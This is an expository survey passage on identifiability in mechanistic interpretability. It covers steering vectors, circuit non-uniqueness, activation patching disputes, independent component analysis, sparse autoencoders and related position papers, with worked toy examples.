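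Steering also moves activations outside the range that the model computes from ordinary text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under assumptions meant to hold in practice, that almost surely no prompt produces the same internal state as steering.

A counting argument makes it plausible that no prompt can reproduce a steered activation. There are only countably many prompts, so without steering the model can produce only countably many activations at a given layer and token position. Adding αv to one of these gives a different point for each α, so only countably many values of α give an activation that some prompt also produces. If α is drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one no prompt produces the steered activation.

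The paper also looks for matching prompts in three language models. Trying every possible prompt would take too long, so it uses SipIt, an algorithm for recovering a prompt from its activations, and separately fills prompts with many examples of the desired behaviour. One of the steering vectors it tests affects whether a model refuses requests, such as one for a program to hack into a secure network. The searches support the theorem, but a failed search alone cannot prove that no matching prompt exists.

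The theorem does not imply that steered activations are far from ordinary ones. Changing one entry by a billionth would usually move an activation out of a countable set. It also does not rule out a prompt that leads to the same text, since different activations can produce the same output.

Steering can reveal how the later layers respond to activations that prompts never produce, such as (x, ½, x) in the small network whose activation is normally (x, 0, x).

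## Circuits and algorithms that fit the same network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding the algorithm it runs. The unknown here is an explanation, which specifies the units and connections that produce the behaviour and what they compute. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's tests can single out one explanation. They call explanations identifiable if exactly one of them meets a fixed standard of validity. They took the term from Rothenberg's 1971 article but not his theorem, which relies on derivatives and has no counterpart for a discrete choice among circuits.

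### Three tests of an explanation

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that contains a path from input to output. To test one, a researcher deletes everything else and runs what is left. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output S(x) differs from the full network's output g(x):

error = 1 − (1/n) Σₓ 1[S(x) = g(x)],

where n is the number of inputs and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

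The second test concerns what the circuit computes. A mapping assigns a group of units to each variable of an algorithm, and a rule translates the group's activations into a value of that variable. The mapping is consistent if running the network forward and then translating gives the same value as translating first and then running the algorithm.

XOR returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute it with the hidden units h₁ = relu(a + b) and h₂ = relu(a + b − 1) and the output h₁ − 2h₂. We can interpret h₁ as "a or b" and h₂ as "a and b", counting any activation above 0.5 as true. When both inputs are 1, the activations are 2 and 1, so both statements are true, and the algorithm "OR but not AND" returns 0, as does the network. The mapping is also consistent on the other three inputs.

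The third test uses interchange interventions. The researcher runs the network on a source input, records an activation, and inserts it into a run on a different input, called the base. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after these swaps.

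This test can separate explanations that the second test can't. Suppose the proposed last step of the XOR network is "exactly one of OR and AND" instead of "OR but not AND". The two rules differ only when OR is false and AND is true, which never happens on an ordinary input. But if the base is (1, 1) and the source for h₁ is (0, 0), the network outputs 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as false, as "OR but not AND" predicts. The other rule predicts true.

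### What counts as the data

In Basse and Bojinov's scheme, each explanation is a candidate, and the observation map takes it to the outputs it predicts. For circuit error, these are the circuit's outputs on the test inputs. For IIA, they are the algorithm's outputs after each swap. The explanations with a perfect score resemble an equivalence class.

The analogy with statistical parameters is loose in two respects. First, a statistical parameter's true value generated the data, whereas a network's outputs come from its weights, which the researcher already has. Second, a statistical parameter has only one true value, but two circuits that each reproduce the network's outputs may both be correct accounts of what those parts of the network can do alone. They conflict only if someone claims that each is the part the network relies on. Méloux and colleagues nevertheless count two explanations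 as incompatible whenever they name different algorithms or different locations.

Under IIA, the explanation also determines the experiment. Testing whether OR is located in a particular unit means swapping that unit, so perfect scores for the first and second units come from different interventions. Two equivalent parameter values, by contrast, assign the same probabilities to the same data.

A score also depends on how often each intervention occurs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes such scores as averages over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests how well an explanation holds up under mild disturbance, and raising the probability to 0.5 makes the test much more demanding. Asiaee also derives confidence intervals that stay valid when a researcher checks the results repeatedly.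 These intervals account only for sampling error, so even a very narrow interval around 99% for one circuit does not rule out that another circuit scores just as well.

### Explanations as parameters

In the later paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) concede that identifiability had been only an analogy in this field, and propose to apply the concept literally. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to pictures of people. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar artefact using a language model with random weights. A simple probe of its activations could still predict, to some extent, whether film reviews were positive.

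They define an interpretability task by a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set E of admissible explanations and a measure D of error. An explanation e has the loss

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives).

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest loss, apart from symmetries accepted in advance, such as rotations of the activations.

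A task is identifiable in this sense if one circuit fits better than every other, even if its fit isn't exact. If one circuit answers 90% of the questions correctly and every other circuit answers at most 89% correctly, the task is identifiable, although the best circuit is wrong 10% of the time. This kind of identifiability is therefore not evidence that an explanation is true.

The proposal helps separate claims that researchers often conflate. The average effect of disabling a component is identifiable, because a researcher can disable it and measure the result. The location of the mechanism is a different estimand, and it isn't identifiable if another component could produce the behaviour by itself. Méloux and colleagues call their framework tentative and leave open which tasks are identifiable.

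### Counting explanations of XOR

In the 2025 experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, and 85 had zero error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. After leaving out any mapping contained in a larger one, they had 159 mappings with perfect IIA, which they call minimal, including some for each algorithm.

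Some of these explanations barely differ. An appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from a similar network. Many of them give every unit the same truth value on all four inputs and differ only on combinations that never occur, like the two rules for the last step above. Merging those leaves six, which differ in where they set the threshold between true and false. One unit, for instance, has three levels of activation, so it computes "not both" with one threshold and "neither" with another.

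The number of circuits can also be inflated, because adding a connection that has no effect to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Three such connections turn one circuit into eight, so the 85 circuits may represent far fewer mechanisms. Still, there were six interpretations rather than one, and the search that used interventions also failed to find a unique answer. In the appendix's network, four of the 56 formulas for XOR fitted perfectly.

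As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

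The median number of interpreted circuits rose about 24,000-fold, but the number of candidate sets of connections grew even faster. A network with two units per hidden layer has 10 connections and one with five has 40, so the number of possible sets rises from 2¹⁰ to 2⁴⁰, about a billionfold. Larger networks therefore have more explanations, but a randomly chosen candidate isn't necessarily more likely to fit.

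Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate, and the reduction was significant for up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a network with more to do has less spare capacity. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness. Simpler tasks left the networks with a single causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits, which is another reason not to equate the number of circuits with the number of mechanisms.

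### From toy networks to language models

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large network. Méloux and colleagues did a partial search on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units. They searched only the three small layers, which together are about the size of the XOR network, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these, joined to the whole of the wide layers, gives a circuit for the full classifier, so the classifier has at least 3,209. Because all of these circuits include the wide layers in full, the result gives little information about alternatives within those layers.

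Several papers from 2026 look for alternative circuits in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The proof relies on the number of subsets of components. Twenty components have over a million subsets, so if each subset's total contribution to a score lies between 0 and 100, two of those totals must differ by less than 0.0001. If the model's answer leads by more than that, swapping one subset for the other doesn't change the answer. The theorem therefore shows approximate agreement, not exact equality of outputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence that non-identifiability persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

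Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons in three small language models. One question required the model to identify the hero of *The Lion King*, Simba, in order to name the villain, Scar. Copying the neurons' activations from a question about the hero made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba", and copying just four was enough. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer in 3 of the 10 questions where the full group did so for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

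Such alternatives were more common when the correct answer's logit had only a small lead. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was less than 4, and in 4 of 13 where it was larger, though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. Two subsets that both flip an answer may still change the logits by different amounts, in which case they aren't observationally equivalent to someone who can read the logits.

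Yavuz also shows how much the results depend on the intervention. In a task about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the lead of the correct answer by 27%, which might suggest that they hold the name of the capital. But replacing their activations with values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue that patching a direction can affect the output through a dormant pathway, which the network does not use on ordinary inputs. Their example is the small network from the discussion of steering vectors, with activation (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. Patching along (1, 1, 0) has the same effect on the output as patching h₃. If we patch from x = 5 into x = 1, either patch raises the output by 4. Patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, and patching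 along (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) together has no effect. One could say either that the first two entries play no part in the computation or that they carry two signals that cancel out.

They then looked for the same phenomenon in GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences about two people, one of whom is named twice. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John then gives some milk to someone, the next word should be "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect on the output. The direction was supposed to encode which name came first.

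Makelov and colleagues patched along the trained direction in a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, which reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by 46.7%. Much of the direction lay in the null space of the layer's output weights, and removing that part cut the effect to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the lead. Patching along a trained direction in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7%, and still by 127.5% without the part that the relevant later components don't read. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name usually came out ahead. They concluded that the first direction worked mainly through a dormant pathway and that the model really uses the second.

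Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that this test also rejects h₃, the one entry that everyone agrees carries the signal in the small network (*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, 2024). The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the full direction from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 5, but patching along the remainder gives only 1.8.

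That calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length. Patching along the line it spans requires rescaling it to length 1, and then the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but it removes this counterexample. However, the rescaled test can't detect the case that motivated it, the dormant direction (1, 1, 0). The small network has only one output, so every remainder lies along (0, 2, 1), and the test gives 5 for that direction too. This problem doesn't carry over directly to GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 entries and remainders can point in many directions.

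Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch in the unimportant layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the patch in the residual stream, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. They point out that the correct name's lead can halve when its probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average lead in this experiment was about 3.5 logits, so a 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one layer even if it seldom changes the answer.

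Their more basic objection is that such a direction is not illusory at all. If we rotate the small network's activation space, (1, 1, 0) becomes a single unit that carries a copy of x, and the network computes x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but reply that a similar rotation in a real model would mix components that do different jobs, such as attention heads and the layers between them. They also find it implausible that every layer between two communicating components contains signals that happen to cancel. They found such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

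The two sides have different estimands. Wu and colleagues want an algorithm whose behaviour matches the network's under a given set of interchanges, and a successful patch is direct evidence of such a match. Makelov and colleagues want to know which route the information takes when nobody intervenes. A successful patch alone isn't enough to show this, and they admit that a "ground truth" explanation is hard to define. They advise patching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no information can bypass the patch at that position, and checking how other components read from and write to the patched direction.

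### Whether an explanation has to be unique

A pragmatist would say that an explanation needs only to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues took this view seriously in 2025 and adopted it in their later paper. They mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

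Every explanation in an equivalence class makes the same predictions in the regime that defines the class, so any of them will do for prediction there. Outside that regime they may disagree, as Koopmans's true and forged demand curves did once a government fixed the price. This can also happen with circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its alternative circuits were functionally interchangeable and found that they were not.

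The lack of uniqueness matters even to someone who only wants to control a network's behaviour. Suppose either of two separate circuits is enough to produce a behaviour. Someone who has found only one of them may be able to use it to induce the behaviour, but disabling it won't stop the behaviour, because the other circuit remains. To remove the behaviour reliably, they need to know all the circuits that can produce it, or something those circuits have in common.

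One could restore uniqueness by always choosing the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this works, since several circuits may be equally small, and they ask why one extra unit should disqualify a completely different explanation. Koopmans and Reiersol's warning also applies here, so a preference for small circuits needs some justification besides making the answer unique. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for everything it leaves out, and in testing it against several criteria at once.

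### Comparing algorithms without finding them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the narrower question of whether two networks run the same algorithm, whatever it is. This may be answerable even if the algorithm isn't identifiable, much as the gauge on the tank reveals a − b but not a. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

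Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether a variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same network than to those of the other network's variants. It measures closeness by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an algorithm, variants of the same network should be closer about half the time. If p is the fraction of comparisons in which they are closer, the score, called congruity, is 1 − |2p − 1|. It is 1 when p is a half and 0 when variants of the same network are always closer.

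Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

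They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with Mary and John. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had likewise found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. If Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B run the same algorithm, researchers could study the small model and apply the result to the large one.

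The method doesn't require naming the algorithm, but it does require a circuit to determine which parts of the network may be altered. Sun and Toneva took the circuits for GPT-2 and Pythia from the earlier studies. If several circuits fit a model equally well, the choice among them could affect the variants and therefore the score.

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate the distance between two interpretations to the distance between the networks' activations. Under their assumptions, the interpretations must differ if the activations differ by more than differences in output and approximation error can explain. Similar activations imply similar interpretations only if each interpretation is detailed enough that all its implementations resemble one another. An interpretation that specifies only the outputs, by contrast, fits every network that produces them, so finding that two networks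 share it reveals nothing about how either one works.

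## Assumptions that make a direction or feature identifiable

The first version of Venkatesh and Kurapath's steering paper included a proposition listing several sufficient conditions for restoring identifiability: statistical independence, sparsity, data from several environments, and constraints linking several layers. The later version dropped the proposition, and neither version tested the conditions. The conditions are not necessary, because a researcher who can record activations can learn the average difference in activations between formal and informal prompts without any of them. Such conditions come from older work on recovering hidden variables, which includes proofs of what each one achieves.

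### Identifiable up to what

These proofs rarely show that a parameter is strictly identifiable. If T is a set of transformations of the parameter, then θ is identifiable up to T when every θ′ that gives the same distribution as θ can be obtained by applying a transformation in T to θ. Strict identifiability is the case in which T contains only the identity transformation.

Suppose the data are x = As, where s is a list of hidden values, called sources, and each column of the matrix A is the direction in which one source moves the data. Swapping two columns along with their sources leaves x unchanged, and so does doubling a column and halving its source. A is therefore identifiable at best up to reordering and rescaling of its columns. This determines the lines along which the sources act, but not which line belongs to which source. If one source were the formality of a text, a researcher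 would still have to find its line, for instance by steering a language model along each line and reading the text it generates.

Identifiability up to an invertible linear map is much weaker because it determines only the subspace the columns span. Any other set of directions that spans the same subspace is equivalent.

### Independent sources that are not Gaussian

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources are independent and that A is invertible. It can be used to separate signals that several instruments have recorded as mixtures. By convention, each source has mean 0 and variance 1. This convention does not determine the rotation of A, as *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) shows for models that do not restrict the shape of the hidden distribution.

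Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, show why Gaussian sources hide the rotation. The density of n such sources is (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖s‖²), which depends only on the length of s. Let A be a rotation U. To find the density of x, we substitute s = Uᵀx. Rotations change neither volumes nor lengths, so

p(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖Uᵀx‖²) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖x‖²).

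U has dropped out, so every rotation gives the same data distribution. Counting also shows that the data can't determine A. With two sources, A has four entries, but a Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fully determined by its covariance matrix, which here has only three distinct entries.

Now let each source be a fair coin flip, equal to 1 or −1. If A leaves the sources unchanged, the data fall on the four points (±1, ±1). If A rotates them by 45 degrees, the data fall on (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). The two cases have the same covariance but different distributions. A rotation maps the original four points onto themselves only if its angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, and such a rotation can only reorder the sources and change their signs.

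One way to find the sources is to look for the least Gaussian combination. If w₁² + w₂² = 1, the average fourth power of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ is 1 + 4w₁²w₂². This equals 1 for either source alone and 2 for an equal mixture, while a Gaussian variable with the same variance has 3. Mixing moves the value towards the Gaussian one, as the central limit theorem suggests. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the identifiability proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s, though a 1994 article by Comon made it well known.

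Independence is doubtful for concepts in text, since honest answers may also tend to be harmless. The mixing also has to be linear. If x can be any invertible function of s, we can replace x₁ by its percentile and x₂ by its percentile among cases with the same x₁. These two percentiles are independent and uniformly distributed for any continuous data, so their independence does not show that they are the original sources.

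### Sparsity and the choice of basis

In the earlier example with three activation entries and two varying logits, the vectors (1, 0, 0) + t(1, 1, −1) = (1 + t, t, −t) all had the same effect. The vector has one nonzero entry when t = 0, two when t = −1, and three for any other t. A researcher who assumes that the true vector has a single nonzero entry can therefore conclude that t = 0.

We can also write the same vectors in the basis (0, −1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their coordinates are then (1, 1 + t, −1 − t), and only t = −1 leaves a single nonzero coordinate, so the same assumption now selects (0, −1, 1). The outputs don't determine which basis is right. The basis given by the entries of a transformer's residual stream isn't special either, because in a model with RMSNorm we can rotate the whole stream without changing the function.

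A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the appropriate directions from the activations. Its dictionary usually contains more directions than the activation has entries, so an activation can have several decompositions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition for uniqueness based on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different decompositions that each use at most m directions. If two existed, subtracting one from the other would give a linear dependence among at most 2m directions, which the condition rules out.

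For example, the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) has a spark of 3, because any two of its directions are linearly independent but all three together are not. Decompositions that use one direction are therefore unique. If a decomposition can use two directions, (1, 1) can be written either as the third direction alone or as the sum of the first two. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable in general, so researchers rely on substitute conditions.

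The spark condition assumes a known dictionary, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identifiable even if their number is unknown, under conditions that include a limit on how many features each data point contains. The features identified are the smallest set that accounts for the data.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask instead whether independent training runs would agree. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, two runs give approximately the same dictionary and decompositions, apart from order and sign. They also prove that agreement on the dictionary is not enough, because for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations equally well but uses different directions on some inputs.

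The positive result from Nelson and colleagues requires the dictionary to approximately preserve lengths. If z lists the coefficients of a decomposition and D is the dictionary, ‖Dz‖² must be close to ‖z‖². The classical version of this condition covers every small set of directions, which is too many to check, so they check only sets that combine the directions active on two actual inputs. For any two directions, the data must also include a pair of inputs, one using the first direction and the other using the second, that have no directions in common. They report that trained dictionaries approximately meet the length condition and that their modified autoencoders are more stable than standard ones.

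Stability is necessary but not sufficient to show that a method finds the model's own features. Software that always returns the shortest solution would give the farmer the same fertilizer coefficients every time, even if they were wrong. Features that agree between runs may also still differ between dictionaries of different sizes. Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

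### What must change between environments

Even Gaussian sources can be identifiable if their variances change between environments. Suppose two sources both have variance 1 in one environment and have variances 4 and 1 in another, while the mixing matrix A is the same rotation U in both. In the first environment, the covariance matrix of x is the identity for every U, so it can't be used to identify U. In the second, it is U diag(4, 1) Uᵀ. If U is a rotation by 45 degrees, this matrix has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Its eigenvectors lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are the directions of the two sources.

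The variances have to change by different factors. If both had risen to 4, the second covariance matrix would have been four times the identity, and we still couldn't have identified U. A also has to stay fixed. The second environment would look the same if both variances were still 1 and the first column of A had doubled, or if A had changed to a different matrix with the same AAᵀ as that doubled version. The macroeconomists' test of two theories of output also depended on one equation staying fixed when the money rule changed.

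In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues extended this idea to nonlinear mixing. They assumed that the researcher also records an auxiliary variable, such as a label or time period, and that the sources are independent of one another given its value. The sources' distributions must vary enough with this variable, while the mixing function stays the same.

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) needs fewer environments because it aims to recover only some of the hidden structure. In its model, an observation is x = f(z), where z is hidden and f may be highly nonlinear. A simple concept, such as redness, is a direction a in the hidden space, and u = aᵀz measures how red an image is. The data consist of one general collection of images and several filtered for particular concept values.

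Suppose one collection of images is filtered for a redness of 3 and another for a redness of 1, with Gaussian errors of variance 1 in judging redness. Filtering for a value b multiplies the density of an image with redness u by a constant times exp(−½(b − u)²). When we divide the first collection's density by the second's, the general distribution of images and the u² terms in the exponents cancel, so the logarithm of the ratio is 2u plus a constant. The two collections therefore determine the redness of every image up to scale and shift, however complicated f is.

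Identifying several concepts requires filters that vary enough between collections. In particular, for any two concepts, some collection must be filtered for the first but not the second. Both f and the concept directions must stay the same across collections. Under these conditions, n + 2 collections, including the general one, are typically enough to identify n concepts up to order, scale and shift. Five concepts would therefore need seven collections, whereas adapting the 2020 proof to this setting would require eleven. Most methods that recover the whole hidden space would need about a thousand collections if the space had a thousand dimensions.

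Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with two to four concepts. They matched each recovered concept with a true one and averaged the correlations. This score, the mean correlation coefficient, was between 0.86 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect recovery.

They also steered the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model towards truthful answers. The usual average-difference vector raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 28.8%, and a version that gives more weight to training pairs resembling the current question raised it to 29.5%. This experiment does not test the theorem, because they assumed that LLaMA's training had recovered the hidden variables up to a linear map.

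Their explanation of why average differences work also requires varied data. If the pairs of true and false answers also differ in many ways unrelated to truthfulness, those differences cancel out in the average, which leaves the direction of truthfulness. They do not cancel if they always go the same way.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

A result published by Roeder, Metz and Kingma in 2021 gives conditions under which f(x), the activation that feeds a language model's last layer, is identifiable up to a linear map. Let gᵢ be the weight vector for token i, so that the logit is f(x)ᵀgᵢ. As in the softmax classifier, the probabilities determine the differences between logits, f(x)ᵀ(gᵢ − gⱼ). Suppose a second model, with activations f′(x) and weight vectors gᵢ′, gives the same probabilities for every prompt. Then Gf(x) = G′f′(x), where the rows of G are differences gᵢ − gⱼ and the rows of G′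 are the corresponding differences in the second model. If the tokens are varied enough that some choice of rows makes G invertible, then f(x) = G⁻¹G′f′(x).

Identifying directions only up to a linear map is not enough for steering, because the map can mix the directions for language and formality, so that each recovered vector changes both. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses sparsity to remove the mixing. It trains an autoencoder on the differences between the activations for pairs of texts. For example, one text might describe a pretty pink round matte frame, and the other an ugly grey round metallic frame. Only three of the five concepts in each text change, and the method doesn't need labels for which ones.

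The theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. The activation is a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of the concepts that change are linearly independent. There can therefore be at most as many such concepts as activation entries.
3. The changes span every dimension of the space of changing concepts.
4. The changes are diverse. For every concept k, the pairs in which k stays fixed must between them change all the others. Whenever several concepts change together, the amounts must also follow a continuous distribution, which excludes a fixed ratio.

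The first three assumptions identify the coordinates up to a linear map, and the fourth narrows this to reordering and rescaling. For example, suppose half of the pairs change only language and the other half change only formality. In the true coordinates, each pair has one nonzero change. If we replace the two coordinates with their sum and difference, each pair has two. If we replace only the first coordinate with the sum, the average is 1.5. Only reordering and rescaling keep the average at 1, so the sparsest description is the true one, up to order and scale. Joshi and colleagues prove that this holds in general under their assumptions. It can hold even if all but one of the concepts change in every pair, as long as the unchanged concept is not always the same one.

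If language and formality always change together by unrelated amounts, every choice of coordinates typically gives two nonzero changes, so sparsity cannot identify the true coordinates. Sparsity can also fail when the two change in a fixed ratio. Suppose a third of the pairs change only language, a third change only formality, and a third change both, with formality changing twice as much as language. The true coordinates give an average of 4/3 nonzero changes per pair. Coordinates with one axis along language and the other along the combined change give the same average.

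The proof also limits the average number of nonzero changes to its true value, which nobody knows for real text. In practice, training replaces this count with the sum of the changes' absolute values, which is easier to optimize.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The mean correlation coefficients below are for Gemma. GemmaScope is a set of ordinary sparse autoencoders, and the linear probe was trained with labels.

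| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The large gap for correlated concepts is the best evidence for the theory, because ordinary autoencoders should confuse such concepts. When only language varies, there is no other varying concept to confuse it with, so a high score is weaker evidence of identifiability. For refusal, the advantage over GemmaScope is smaller than the reported variation between runs, and a score of 0.62 is far from recovery up to rescaling.

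The steering vectors also transferred to new words. A vector for translating English into French, learned from words about occupations, worked better on household objects than vectors from ordinary autoencoders did. Joshi and colleagues measured how well a vector worked by comparing it with the actual difference between activations. This measure does not compare logits, so the result does not contradict Venkatesh and Kurapath's proposition.

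### Proposals for practice

Three position papers from 2026 ask researchers to state what their evidence can identify. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want authors to specify the estimand, the intervention class (the changes to the network that the claim covers) and the equivalence class that the evidence leaves unresolved. They illustrate an equivalence class with two iron filings, one magnetized and one not. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up would not distinguish them, but a magnet would. In this report's terms, the magnet provides a richer regime.

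They also suggest that the necessary precision depends on the task. A linear classifier works equally well after any invertible linear map of the activations, because the map preserves whether a flat boundary can separate two groups. Steering may require only the subspace containing a group of related concepts, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions.

A pilot study used Pearl's three levels of causation to compare 186 claims from 50 papers with their evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, but that figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without any causal meaning.

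McCormick (2026), in *Position*, similarly asks researchers who use machine learning in science to state their identifying assumptions, run tests for which rival explanations predict different results, or report the explanations that remain. These researchers often measure only proxies for the causes they study. In the nineteenth century, for example, foul smells predicted disease, and cleaning up often improved health. Both facts fitted the theory that bad air causes disease as well as the theory that germs do. More records of the same kind could not have decided between the theories, because doing so required evidence that separated the smells from exposure to particular microbes.

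Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether interpretability papers state such assumptions. None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section dedicated to them, though six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu chose these papers deliberately rather than at random, and one person coded them, so the result does not show how common it is for papers to state these assumptions.

They then extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year. An abstract would rarely show whether the main text has such a section, so the second result adds little to the first. The coders also agreed only weakly about how fully the papers disclosed their assumptions.

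Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that identifies it. The main text would list the assumptions, test at least one of them or show how the results depend on it, and explain what follows if the assumptions fail. For the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, one assumption would be that patching does not activate a parallel pathway. Makelov and colleagues later raised the possibility that it does. If this assumption had been stated, reviewers could have asked for a test of it.

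### Methods that work without a guarantee

A pragmatist can object that interpretability methods already work without proofs of identifiability. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that steering vectors can induce refusal, probes can predict sentiment, and concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. They also discuss a proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge methods by their results on well-chosen proxy tasks rather than by whether they recover an underlying structure.

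Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy may not generalize. Edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes and steering vectors can fail on new kinds of text. Like equivalent circuits, two directions may produce the same results on every test prompt but different results elsewhere. An identifiability theorem states the assumptions that rule out the alternatives, so a researcher can check those assumptions before relying on the method.

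This reply is convincing when nobody can test a method under the conditions in which it will be used. Otherwise, a direct test is better evidence than a theorem whose assumptions may not hold. Performance can also improve as identifiability gets worse. When the sparse shift autoencoders had more hidden dimensions than there were changing concepts, their mean correlation coefficients fell substantially, but steering became more accurate.

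The theorems are still useful for finding gaps in the data. If every formal prompt is an email and every informal one is a text message, formality and medium always change together, which violates the assumption of diverse changes. A researcher can spot this by reading the prompts before extracting any vector. Adding formal text messages and informal emails would fix it.
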